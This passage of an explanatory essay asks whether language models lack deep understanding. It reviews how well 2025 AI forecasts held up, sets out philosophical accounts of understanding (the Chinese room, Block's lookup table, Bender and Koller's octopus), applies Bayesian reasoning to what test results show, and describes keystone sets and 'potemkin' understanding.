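Around the end of 2024, the AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, ran a survey asking for numerical forecasts for the end of 2025. The 421 respondents came mostly from the social network X and the publication's newsletter. Epoch AI describes them as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half thought that by 2030 unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

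| Question | Value at the time | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (professional cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
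| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The median forecast was very close on RE-Bench and FrontierMath, somewhat high on SWE-bench Verified, and low on the other three questions. Accuracy was easier because the forecasts looked only a year ahead, while participants in the 2022 tournament had to look about two years ahead on MATH and MMLU and almost three on the Olympiad. It also helped that OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 while the survey was open, so anyone who answered after that knew that the best FrontierMath score had already risen from 2% to 24%.

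RE-Bench is the only benchmark in the table whose scale is tied to human experts. It has seven open-ended problems, such as making code run faster on a graphics chip. The working code provided at the start counts as 0, and the level that human experts reached counts as 1. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 1.13, so it did better than the experts on average, as the median respondent had predicted. However, that score covers only five of the seven problems, and Epoch AI warns that the problems are much tidier than real AI research. They give quick feedback, and few things happen at once.

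Epoch AI also looked at the reasons respondents gave. On Cybench, many thought companies would avoid publishing high scores because a model that wins security contests might look dangerous. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch found the respondents' arguments for fast progress convincing and was puzzled that the score had not come closer to 90%. It doubted that faulty questions were the cause, since it estimated the error rate at 5–10%. OpenAI's 2026 audit of the benchmark found a higher error rate.

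Revenue was the biggest surprise. The starting figure was out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, but even tripling the corrected figure would give $19.2 billion, well short of the actual $30.4 billion. Cotra, who came third in the survey, reports in a post for Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue.

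The accuracy of these forecasts is weak evidence of whether the models understood anything, since someone who believes that models lack deep understanding could have predicted every score in the table correctly. Respondents who expected machines to overtake human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Epoch AI explains that people who agree about benchmarks can still disagree about the future, because one of them may think that benchmark scores are a poor guide to what AI can do elsewhere.

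Other forecasters did much worse, even over short periods. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviews the forecasts he made in August 2025 as a member of a panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute. He expected a FrontierMath score of 32% at the end of 2026, but the best model had already reached 40% by the end of 2025. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a competitive programming benchmark, he expected 23% by the end of 2026, but the best model reached 53% in 2025. His forecasts were higher than most. Todd blames part of the error on thinking in percentage points. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a score takes as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%.

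He also cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem in mathematics. OpenAI claimed to have solved one in September 2026, though mathematicians have not yet confirmed the result.

### Forecasts that expected too much

Taylor reached nearly the opposite conclusion from Todd, finding that most of the predictions about 2025 she collected had overestimated AI. In April 2024, Elon Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025, which Taylor graded "mostly false". Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem during 2025, and none did. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Taylor judged this false in any sense that matters, because counting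 lines of code is a poor way to measure who does the work.

One user of X predicted that by the end of 2025 a model would score 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many fields. The best score that Taylor found was 37.2%.

Agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, disappointed many people. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, predicted that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and the AI Forecast Ledger counts this as a miss. The site checks its grades with two language models, so its verdicts deserve some caution, but Newport agreed. He quotes Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, who thought the industry had been making "overpredictions" and preferred to speak of a decade of agents.

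*AI 2027*, a scenario that five researchers published in early 2025, had mixed results. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the team behind the scenario gave itself credit for predicting that agents would be able to place orders but would struggle to find many users. Progress was slower than the scenario predicted, however. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports the team's February 2026 estimate that progress had reached about two-thirds of the expected pace. By October, Todd put the figure at 70–90%.

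Todd and Taylor disagree mainly because they looked at different kinds of forecast. Todd relied largely on panels and surveys that asked many people for the same number. Taylor collected striking statements by individuals, and she points out that people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make them. The forecasts also covered different subjects, with the panels underestimating benchmark results and revenue and the individuals overestimating changes such as the replacement of half of all office jobs. A model could well exceed the forecasts for contest problems and still fall short of those for office work.

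That pattern fits the claim that models would excel at many tasks without deep understanding, but it fits other explanations equally well, including poor tools, slow adoption by companies and the serious consequences of mistakes. A forecast that agents would disappoint counts as a forecast of missing understanding only if that was the predicted cause.

### Forecasts of missing understanding

Few people made a checkable prediction of that kind. Taylor made one in 2023, about a puzzle that models of the time could not reliably solve. The solver must write a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and exactly two where a word appears three times in a row. A person can write "red red blue blue green green green grey grey grey" and add ten more words, all different. Taylor thought that by 2025 models might solve this exact puzzle but would probably still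 fail on a similar one that people find easy. In her review, she graded the prediction false and said she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

Her prediction was testable because it specified a kind of problem, a deadline and a standard of comparison, and it turned out to be wrong. But it covers only one narrow skill, and a model that arranges repeated words correctly might still understand economics or medicine poorly.

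Gary Marcus, a scientist and well-known critic of language models, has made far more predictions. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he was highly confident that "reasoning flubs" and hallucinations (false statements made confidently) would continue to trouble generative AI. They did, but he didn't say how often they would have to occur for the prediction to be correct. One error by one model would be enough, and so would a model that made a tenth as many errors as before.

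Another of Marcus's predictions is much closer to being checkable. On 30 December 2024, he and Miles Brundage published a bet about what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, using ten tasks they had agreed on. Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI that October, expected rapid progress.

Four are things they thought one might expect of an ordinary adult:

- watch a new film, follow the plot twists, know when to laugh, and explain the characters' conflicts and motives
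- read a new novel and answer similar questions, going beyond the literal text
- write engaging short biographies and obituaries without made-up facts
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it

Two require the skill of an expert:

- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing any cases
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language

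The other four are at the limits of what the most capable people can do:

- write books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help
- write screenplays worthy of an Oscar, on the same terms
- make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize, on the same terms
- turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks. If he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity, and otherwise Brundage gives $20,000. Brundage would therefore need to be about 91% sure of winning to break even. A panel of judges will decide, and it may count a task nobody has attempted if it thinks AI could have done it with modest resources, say $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. Different systems may do different tasks, but ten separate specialised systems would not qualify.

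Marcus predicted that no single system would do more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and he said he wouldn't be shocked if none was reliably solved. Taylor judged the prediction correct. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, Marcus agreed that no system had solved more than four "(or maybe any)", and he counted 16 of his 17 high-confidence predictions for the year as right. Neither assessment came from the panel, and Marcus was grading his own prediction, but the two assessments agree. Even if Taylor was too strict about a couple of tasks, the total would probably still be below five.

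The bet remains open. In an early version of *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 54 forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. The same page shows a 99% chance that AI will be able to read a novel and reliably answer questions about it before 2030, and a 90% chance that it will be able to convert arbitrary proofs for checking by then. These forecasts are compatible because the bet has an earlier deadline and Brundage loses if AI fails at more than two tasks. Three of the ten tasks demand work of the standard that wins a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, so Marcus wins if AI fails at those three, even if it succeeds at the other seven.

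A win for Marcus would not show that models lack deep understanding, because plenty of people understand physics and hardly any of them could make a Nobel-worthy discovery. The failures on the easier tasks in 2025 are more informative, but they can also be interpreted in more than one way. A model that invents a legal case may not understand why a brief depends on real ones, or it may understand this and still misremember. The film and novel tasks come closest to testing comprehension directly, since they involve questions about unstated motives. The novel task is probably the one that Taylor thought AI could perhaps already do.

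A win for Brundage might not settle the question either. He and Marcus agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, the "G" in AGI. But Quattrociocchi, Marcus and their colleagues argue in their essay that doing well on individual, often well-known tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, because a system may only be approximating it statistically. The two positions are consistent if the ten tasks are varied and unfamiliar enough to avoid that objection. If they aren't, the objection would apply to any list of tasks, and no score could count against it.

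Marcus has also been too pessimistic at least once. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, predicted in July 2025 that AI would produce world-class mathematicians within about a year. Marcus called this "pure fantasy", according to Todd, who regards Schmidt as one of the few people who foresaw the mathematical results of 2026.

Forecasts of how well language models would perform in 2025 mostly gave numbers and dates, so their errors are easy to measure. Forecasts of benchmark scores were often too low, especially those made more than a year ahead, while broad claims about models replacing people often predicted too much. To make a comparable forecast about understanding, a forecaster would have had to name a concept, choose questions that only someone who grasped it could answer, and state how often models would get them wrong at the end of 2025. Almost nobody did this, so there is no similar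 record of how accurate forecasts about understanding were.

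## What deep understanding is, and whether performance can show it

An examiner needs some view of what grasping a concept involves to write questions that only someone who grasped it could answer. Philosophers have long argued about this, mostly with people in mind. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) review the accounts that researchers could apply to AI. They start from the commonsense idea that understanding something means seeing how its parts are connected. Philosophers disagree about what this "seeing" is, and so about whether good answers can ever establish it.

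### Knowing a fact, knowing why, and understanding a subject

A person can know a fact in isolation. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021), someone can learn that it is raining just by opening her eyes, without knowing why it is raining or when it will stop. Understanding usually takes more effort and always involves connections. Even to understand why her coffee spilled, she has to connect the spill with something else, such as her knee knocking the table.

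Knowing why something is true is closer to understanding but still falls short. Suppose someone tells the statistics student that her friend needed four times as many people to halve his range, and gives her the square-root rule that explains why. She now knows the answer and the reason for it, but if she can't work out that nine times as many people would make the range a third as wide, she doesn't understand the reason.

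Understanding a whole subject, which philosophers call objectual understanding, means grasping many such reasons and how they bear on one another. The claim about language models in 2025 is mainly about this kind of understanding, so one good explanation is weak evidence for it, since that explanation may have been in the model's training data.

Many philosophers hold that the connections a person grasps in understanding something are relations of dependence, such as cause and effect. James Woodward links understanding to the ability to answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An examiner can test this ability by changing one part of a situation and asking what happens to the rest.

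The feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether someone understands. A conspiracy theory can give its believers a strong feeling that everything makes sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher of science Henk de Regt helped revive the study of understanding by separating it from this feeling, which he considers neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. If he is right, a model's claim to understand something is weak evidence that it does, and a lack of feelings wouldn't rule out understanding.

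### Three accounts of understanding

The philosopher Alison Hills wrote in 2016 that understanding why something is true means having a set of abilities. A person who grasps the relationship between a fact and its reason has that relationship under their control, meaning they can explain the fact by the reason, infer the fact from the reason, and do the same in similar cases. The student who has only heard the explanation can repeat it but fails on the similar case of nine times as many people.

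On De Regt's account, a scientist understands a phenomenon if she has a theory of it that she can use well enough to see roughly what follows, without an exact calculation. For example, someone who understands the theory that a gas consists of moving molecules can see that heating a sealed container makes the molecules move faster and hit the walls harder and more often, so the pressure rises. A computer simulation could give the exact pressure to someone who has no idea why it rose. This matters for tests of language models because a model that is allowed to run code can sometimes calculate an answer it couldn't have foreseen.

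Understanding in De Regt's sense requires neither subjective awareness nor a true theory, according to the Brain Inspired interview *BI 225 Henk De Regt*. He and his colleagues have begun working on a possible benchmark that would measure degrees of understanding in both people and AI systems.

Daniel Wilkenfeld defines understanding by what goes on inside the person. In his earlier work, understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one can manipulate to draw useful conclusions. He later described understanding as compression, the ability to derive a lot of useful information about a thing from a short, accurate description. For example, a list of how far an object has fallen after each hundredth of a second, over ten seconds, has 1,000 entries. The formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g is the acceleration due to gravity, replaces the list and covers the times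 in between. But the formula is no help to someone who can't square a number, so the account requires both a compact representation and the skill to use it.

Training a language model to predict text also trains it to compress text, because the better a model predicts a text, the less space is needed to encode it. Critics have used this against language models, calling them "a blurry JPEG of all the text on the Web", one of the slogans Lin collects. On Wilkenfeld's account, good compression counts in a model's favour, provided the model compresses the subject and not only the wording. A model saves some space by learning that "significant" often follows "statistically", but that pattern contains no information about what makes a result significant.

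### Marks that a test can look for

Together the three accounts suggest several marks of understanding, and an examiner can write questions for each. These are examples for confidence intervals:

| Mark of understanding | Question | Good answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a fact | Why does a larger sample give a narrower range? | Chance differences between people partly cancel out in an average. |
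| Predicting the effect of a change | What if people's answers were twice as spread out? | The range would be twice as wide. |
| Working back to a cause | Two surveys of the same population used the same method, but one range is a third as wide. Why might that be? | That survey may have had nine times as many people. |
| Seeing a consequence without calculating | Which is wider, a 95% range or a 99% range? | The 99% range, because it has to be right more often. |
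| Correcting a mistake | A report claims that ten times as many people made the range ten times narrower. What is wrong? | It should be only about 3.2 times narrower. |
| Knowing where a rule stops working | Does the square-root rule hold if all the new people are close relatives of the old ones? | Not in general, because relatives tend to give similar answers. |

Wilkenfeld's idea of compression suggests another sign of understanding, which is visible only across multiple questions. Someone who has the square-root rule can use it for several of these questions, so her answers should be consistent, and so should her mistakes if she has the rule slightly wrong. Someone who has memorised separate answers is more likely to get one question right and fail another that depends on the same idea. Mancoridis and colleagues look for failures of this kind, which they call potemkins.

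A student can show any of these signs of understanding through drilling, and a language model can show them through contamination, when its training data includes the test questions. If the past papers had included a question on why larger samples help, the student would have learned the standard answer along with everything else.

### What makes understanding deep

Understanding comes in degrees. According to *Explicating objectual understanding*, how well a person understands a subject depends on how well she can use a theory of it, how well the theory fits the facts, and how well justified she is in relying on it. She also has to reach some threshold before others will simply say that she understands.

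How far her grasp of the reasons goes also matters. A student may know only that a larger sample gives a narrower range. With more understanding, she knows the square-root rule, and with more still, she can derive it from the way independent chance errors combine in an average. The derivation assumes that the errors are independent, so it also shows her when the rule fails. Suppose her friend recruits everyone through the same club, so that any two people's answers have a small correlation of 0.01. Under the rule, going from 100 people to 400 should halve the width, but here it cuts the width by only about 21%. A student who can derive the rule has a chance of noticing this, while one who has only memorised it will give her friend bad advice.

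Two people can understand a subject and get the same marks on a routine exam even though one understands it much more deeply. The difference appears when an assumption fails or two parts of the subject conflict.

In *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, Freeborn (2026) holds that a system understands a property of a thing if it contains an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, has a stable connection to the thing, and supports reliable prediction. He argues that deep learning systems, which are based on artificial neural networks and include language models, often meet this standard but generally fall short of the scientific ideal. Their internal representations don't line up with the parts of the thing they represent, and they don't explicitly reduce it to simpler principles. They also unify what they have learned only weakly, much like a student who has ten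 separate rules of thumb that happen to work.

Freeborn's position is close to the claim about 2025, since it combines predictive success with shallow understanding. It also shows that "struggles with deep understanding" is a comparison, most naturally with the experts the models beat on tests, since many people who can use statistics couldn't derive the square-root rule either.

### Performance as understanding, and performance as evidence

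Suppose two programs predict how far an object has fallen after a given number of seconds. One, which Chen and colleagues call LOOK-UP, uses a table of past observations. The other, EQUATION, uses the formula d = ½gt². On a test that happens to use times from the table, LOOK-UP gets 83% right and EQUATION gets 76%, because the formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observations.

When Millière and Rathkopf compared a table of sums with a method of adding, the two scored equally. Here the table scores higher. If performance *is* understanding, and this test is the right measure of performance, then LOOK-UP understands falling objects better. Someone who thinks performance is only *evidence* of understanding can look at how the programs work and conclude that EQUATION understands more, because it represents how distance depends on time.

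Chen and colleagues call these ability-based and model-based accounts, and their review doesn't take a side. Hills's account is ability-based, and they describe Wilkenfeld's compression account as a hybrid. A defender of the ability-based view has a good answer to the example, which is to test more abilities. LOOK-UP will fail on times that aren't in its table, just as the table of sums fails on four-digit numbers.

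But then she has to decide which ability the results show. If EQUATION has done well on steel balls, does it understand falling objects in general, or only heavy, compact ones? It would do badly on a feather. Any finite set of tests leaves such questions open, which is one reason to look inside a system as well.

The model-based view also has a problem, because the right internal model isn't enough for understanding if it doesn't affect what a person does. If a brain scan showed that a man's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, but he kept misapplying the law, most people would hesitate to say that he understands it. The definition used for the claim about 2025 combines the two views by requiring both a grasp of the subject and the ability to use it.

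Some philosophers also require a system to have a certain kind of history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from their conversations. Another woman called Alex is so similar that talking to her would have left the therapist in exactly the same internal state. One might still say that the therapist understands only the Alex it has met. This makes no difference to a forecaster, because a system in the same internal state will respond in the same way whichever Alex it talks to.

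### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle published a thought experiment to show that performance cannot amount to understanding, however good it is. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, he follows the rules for manipulating the symbols, and he passes out answers as good as a native speaker's.
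2. He does not understand Chinese.
3. A computer that runs a program does nothing relevant that the man doesn't do when he follows the rules.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough for understanding.

The best-known objection is the systems reply. Its defenders accept that the man doesn't understand Chinese, but argue that the whole system, including the rule book and his notes, may still understand it. The man is only one part of that system, just as a brain cell is only one part of a Chinese speaker, and no single brain cell understands Chinese.

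Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, but he still wouldn't know what any of the symbols meant. Searle's critics replied that the man would be running a second system, and that what he can report in English doesn't reveal what that system understands.

The dispute is over whether a fact about the man carries over to the system he is running. No test of the room's answers can settle it, because both sides accept that the answers are perfect. If Searle is right, a language model could lack understanding and still explain a subject, apply it, adapt it to new cases and correct mistakes in it. His argument gives no reason to expect a model to struggle with any task, so anyone who uses the argument to predict that models will fail at original research needs another premise, such as that no rule book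 could be good enough for original research.

The systems reply raises a practical question about which system is said to understand. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model alone, a model with access to tools such as a search engine, and a model and a person working together. A model that can't multiply large numbers reliably may be able to with a calculator. If a company will use the model with tools, the forecaster should test it with those tools.

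### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block had a different target, the idea that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. A well-known version of this idea is Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Block's argument also applies to understanding:

1. A conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, because there are finitely many things to type.
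2. Programmers could therefore, in principle, list every sensible conversation of that length and store the list in a machine.
3. At each turn, the machine would find a stored conversation that begins like the present one and give its next line. It would converse as well as a person.
4. A machine that only looks up stored lines understands nothing.
5. Therefore, conversing as well as a person is not enough for understanding.

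Most people accept that the table understands nothing. The usual objection is that nobody could build it. If there were on average only ten sensible choices for each word, a 100-word conversation could go in 10^100 ways, while the observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) mentions a similar calculation from early research on language models. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full table of probabilities for ten-word sequences would need up to 10^50 numbers.

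Block's conclusion is about what understanding is, so he needs the table to be possible only in principle, and its impossibility in practice doesn't refute him. That impossibility does mean we can't infer that good conversation is worthless as evidence. If no system that could actually exist can converse well by looking up whole conversations, a machine that converses well must be doing something else. A language model has only billions of weights, far fewer than 10^50, so it has to rely on patterns that each cover many cases.

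Some of those patterns could still be shallow. Borchmann (2025), in *Language Models Model Language*, explains that early language models, which counted short sequences of words, could not recognise that "Anna likes cats" and "Lily loves dogs" are similar. Modern models represent words as long lists of numbers, with similar lists for similar words, so they can apply a pattern from one sentence to the other. This is well beyond what a table can do, but someone could make the same connection without knowing much about cats or dogs.

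The physical objection also works only for open-ended tests. A table for a benchmark of 1,000 fixed questions needs only 1,000 entries. A model whose training data included all the questions and answers could pass, at least in part, the same way Block's machine does. It would be much less able to do this in a long conversation where the examiner chooses each question in response to the last answer.

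### Bender and Koller's octopus

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller turned the debate to systems that learn from text. In their thought experiment, which *Agentic Large Language Models* summarises, two people are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages and starts to impersonate one of them. Small talk goes well, but then the other islander asks for help in defending herself against a bear, and the octopus has nothing useful to offer. The argument can be put like this:

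1. The octopus has met only messages, never the things they are about.
2. The meaning of a message lies in its relation to something outside language.
3. Patterns among messages do not reveal that relation.
4. Therefore, a system that learns only from text cannot learn what the text means, however much of it there is.

Stevan Harnad made a related point in 1990. He compared such a system to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols.

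Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill reply that meaning doesn't always lie in a relation to something outside language, because the meaning of a concept lies largely in how it relates to other concepts. Nobody has seen justice or a prime number, and people learn what "quark" means mostly from its place in a theory. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen accept that words refer to things in the world but deny that each speaker needs her own contact with those things. People can talk about the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community that uses the name. Language models may inherit the reference from the people who wrote their training text.

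For a forecaster, the most informative reply is to dispute the premise that patterns in text reveal nothing about the world, because experiments can test that premise. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared how language models trained only on text represent colour words with how people perceive the colours. To some extent, colours that look similar to people also had similar representations in the models.

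In 2022, Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 a grid written as text and a few examples of direction words such as "left" and "north". The model could then use direction words that were not in the examples. It could still do this when they rotated the whole grid, which changed where every word pointed but preserved the relations between directions. It failed when they scrambled the words so that those relations no longer held. Apparently, the model had learned from text how directions relate to one another and needed only a few examples to apply this to a particular grid. Later studies of models trained on board-game moves support a similar conclusion.

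These results make it hard to deny that text carries some information about how the world is arranged, but they don't show that it carries enough for deep understanding. The experiments tested only simple domains, and knowing how colours relate to one another is much less than knowing what happens when someone mixes two paints. *Agentic Large Language Models* concludes that training on text gives models conceptual structure that mirrors parts of the world, but that their use of it remains sensitive to the statistics of wording.

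The octopus has also read far less than a language model. It failed with the bear after reading only two people's messages, which may never have mentioned bears. A language model has read a great deal of advice about bears, so the story doesn't by itself support a conclusion that holds for any amount of text.

The premise that the system has encountered only messages is also less true than it was in 2020. Many models now take in images and sound, and a model acting as an agent can delete a file and then get an error when it tries to open it. *Agentic Large Language Models* points out, however, that such feedback mostly reaches the model as text and changes its weights only if developers use it for further training. The paper also says there is no known test of whether acting in this way improves a model's representations.

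Bender and Koller predict that a system that learns from text alone will fail when a new situation requires knowledge of the things words refer to. Searle makes no such prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller's claim is more useful to a forecaster because it can turn out to be wrong.

### What success and failure can hide

The psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the linguists' distinction between what someone is capable of and what they do on a particular occasion. A common test of whether children can keep track of other people's beliefs shows why. Someone puts an object away and leaves, another person moves it, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. A child may know that the first person has a false belief about where the object is and still give the wrong answer because she misunderstood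 the question.

Models can fail for reasons that have no close human equivalent. Some could name a celebrity's mother but could not name the celebrity when given the mother. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that models easily reverse such a fact when it is in the prompt, so the failure comes from how training stores facts, although it looked like a failure to understand that the two statements express the same fact. Failing to retrieve a fact is still a weakness and may make a model less useful, but it is different from not understanding what it means to be someone's mother.

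In 2023 Tomer Ullman gave GPT-3.5 a familiar puzzle about a woman who finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". The model correctly predicted that she would expect chocolate. When he made the bag transparent, the model often failed to recognise that she would see the popcorn. Ullman concluded that such models probably have no "theory of mind", the ability to keep track of what others believe.

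Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe a later study in which Zhiqiang Pi and colleagues spelled out what a transparent bag implies, and many of the errors disappeared. The model could apparently represent the woman's beliefs but had not inferred that she could see into the bag. This is a good reply to the claim that it could not track beliefs, but not to the claim that it did not understand the situation, because almost any adult knows without a hint that people can see through a transparent bag.

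People can misjudge a model in two opposite ways. One is anthropomorphism, reading human qualities into a system because its answers sound human. Few people can write well about a subject they have never studied, so fluent prose is good evidence of a person's education. It is much weaker evidence about a model trained on a vast amount of other people's prose.

The other is anthropocentric bias, Millière and Rathkopf's term for dismissing an ability because a model exercises it in an unfamiliar way or falls short of a standard that people don't meet either. For example, people overlook typing errors in sentences whose endings they expect, so a critic who concludes that a model doesn't understand what it reads because it missed such an error may be holding it to a standard people don't meet. If people who understand a subject make the same mistake about as often under the same conditions, the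 mistake is no evidence that the model lacks their understanding.

Lin finds the anthropocentric error in academic publishers' policies. Two publishers state that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". He objects that this treats such thinking as something a system has either fully or not at all. He suggests asking instead which tasks are involved and how reliably a given system performs them.

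### Is broad performance enough?

Borchmann thinks it is a mistake to look for something behind the performance. A model that uses the word "justice" correctly has mastered its relations to "law", "fairness" and thousands of other words, and he calls it "irrelevant" whether this amounts to a human-like understanding. Nobody refuses to use a calculator because it doesn't understand what 1 + 2 truly means. He adds that for most people, even the meaning of a mathematical axiom lies in its role in a formal system.

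The view that performance can show understanding has a respectable history. Ludwig Wittgenstein held that the meaning of a word is its use, and others have inferred that to understand a word is to be able to use it properly. Teachers work on much the same principle. They can't look inside their students' heads, so they pass a student who explains a subject well, solves unfamiliar problems and spots other people's mistakes, without asking further whether she really understands.

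However, the calculator supports Borchmann less than he suggests. People trust a calculator with sums it has never done because engineers know how it works and can show that its method is right for all numbers up to a certain size. Its past answers are a small part of the evidence. Nobody understands a language model's method that well, so users have to rely much more on its past answers, and they still need to know whether those answers came from a general method.

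At the other extreme, some critics deny that language models understand anything at all. The ethicist David Leslie wrote in 2023 that they "stitch together vectorized symbol strings" according to how likely the strings are to occur together, and that they lack the basic capacities for meaning. Critics often support this view by pointing to how simple the training task is. They doubt that a system that learns only to predict the next word could come to understand anything.

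Keller and Eisenmann reply that a simple goal can produce complicated abilities. Evolution selects for survival and reproduction, and it has produced animals that defend territory and form lasting friendships. The comparison shows that the critics' inference is invalid, but not that prediction *has* produced understanding in language models, because evolution has also produced bacteria, which survive and reproduce very well without such complicated abilities.

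Keller and Eisenmann also reject the assumption that a system either has a mental ability at the human level or lacks it completely. People differ in how well they keep track of what others believe. If the ability comes in degrees, one failure cannot show that a system lacks it, nor can one success show that the system has it fully.

In a 2022 survey conducted before ChatGPT's release, specialists in language processing were about evenly divided on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Part of the disagreement is over what "understand" should mean, which no test will resolve. The rest is over what models will do in new situations. People who define the word differently can still agree on a test of this, provided each side states in advance how likely it thinks models are to pass.

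### How much a test result should change a forecast

A simple calculation shows why this matters. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from any study. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that a model understands some subject and that it relies on shortcuts. She gives it a test that a system with understanding would pass with probability 0.9. A system that relies on shortcuts would pass it with probability 0.8, perhaps because the questions are standard ones that appear in many textbooks. The model passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it understands is now

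0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53.

The pass has told her almost nothing, even though a system with understanding was very likely to pass.

Now suppose she uses a harder test, with questions that no textbook covers. A system with understanding would pass with probability 0.85 and a system with shortcuts with probability 0.25. After a pass, the probability of understanding is

0.5 × 0.85 / (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.25) ≈ 0.77.

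A model that understands is slightly less likely to pass this test than the easy one, but a pass is much stronger evidence of understanding because a model with only shortcuts would be unlikely to pass. About ten passes on tests like the easy one would provide as much evidence, but only if the tests were independent, which benchmarks with similar questions from similar sources are not.

Failing the harder test is also more informative. It would lower the probability of understanding from 0.5 to about 0.17, compared with about 0.33 for failing the easy test.

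People can draw different conclusions from the same result because they disagree about what shortcuts can achieve. Someone who thinks a system using shortcuts would have an 80% chance of passing the harder test will barely change her mind when the model passes. She should state that estimate before the test, because a critic who raises it after every pass can always attribute the pass to shortcuts.

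The estimate can also change for good reasons. Chen and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Once developers tune their models for the harder test, a system with only shortcuts becomes more likely to pass. If its chance of passing the same questions rises from 0.25 to 0.8, a pass raises the forecaster's probability from 0.5 to only about 0.52.

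## Explaining a concept and using it

If a student defines a haiku as a poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables, her teacher will usually assume she can also recognise one. Mancoridis and colleagues argue that this assumption is much safer for people than for language models.

People tend to misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get that line wrong every time, so a question or two will expose the mistake. An exam designed for people only has to rule out the misunderstandings people have, so it may miss a model's.

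### Keystone sets and potemkins

Mancoridis and colleagues write X for the set of all texts relevant to a concept, such as all the poems that someone might call a haiku. An interpretation of the concept is a function f that assigns 1 to each text it counts as valid and 0 to each text it doesn't. The correct interpretation is f\*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone set S is a minimal set of texts for which the following holds:

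if f is in F_h, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*.

A person who judges every text in S correctly must have the concept right. "Minimal" means that removing any text from S would break this guarantee.

A model has potemkin understanding if its interpretation f matches the correct interpretation f\* on every text in S but differs from it on some other text. Each text the model judges wrongly is called a potemkin, after Potemkin villages, elaborate facades with nothing behind them.

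Suppose people misunderstand haiku in only three ways. Ann thinks the pattern is 5-8-5, Ben accepts any three lines totaling 17 syllables, and Cara accepts any three lines. A model judges haiku correctly by syllable count, except that it accepts every three-line poem about cherry blossom.

| Poem | Correct answer | Ann | Ben | Cara | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5, about a train | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
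| 6-6-5, about a train | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4-9-3, about cherry blossom | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two train poems form a keystone set. The first exposes Ann's mistake and the second exposes Ben's and Cara's, so the set needs both. The model judges both poems correctly and then accepts the cherry blossom poem, which is a potemkin.

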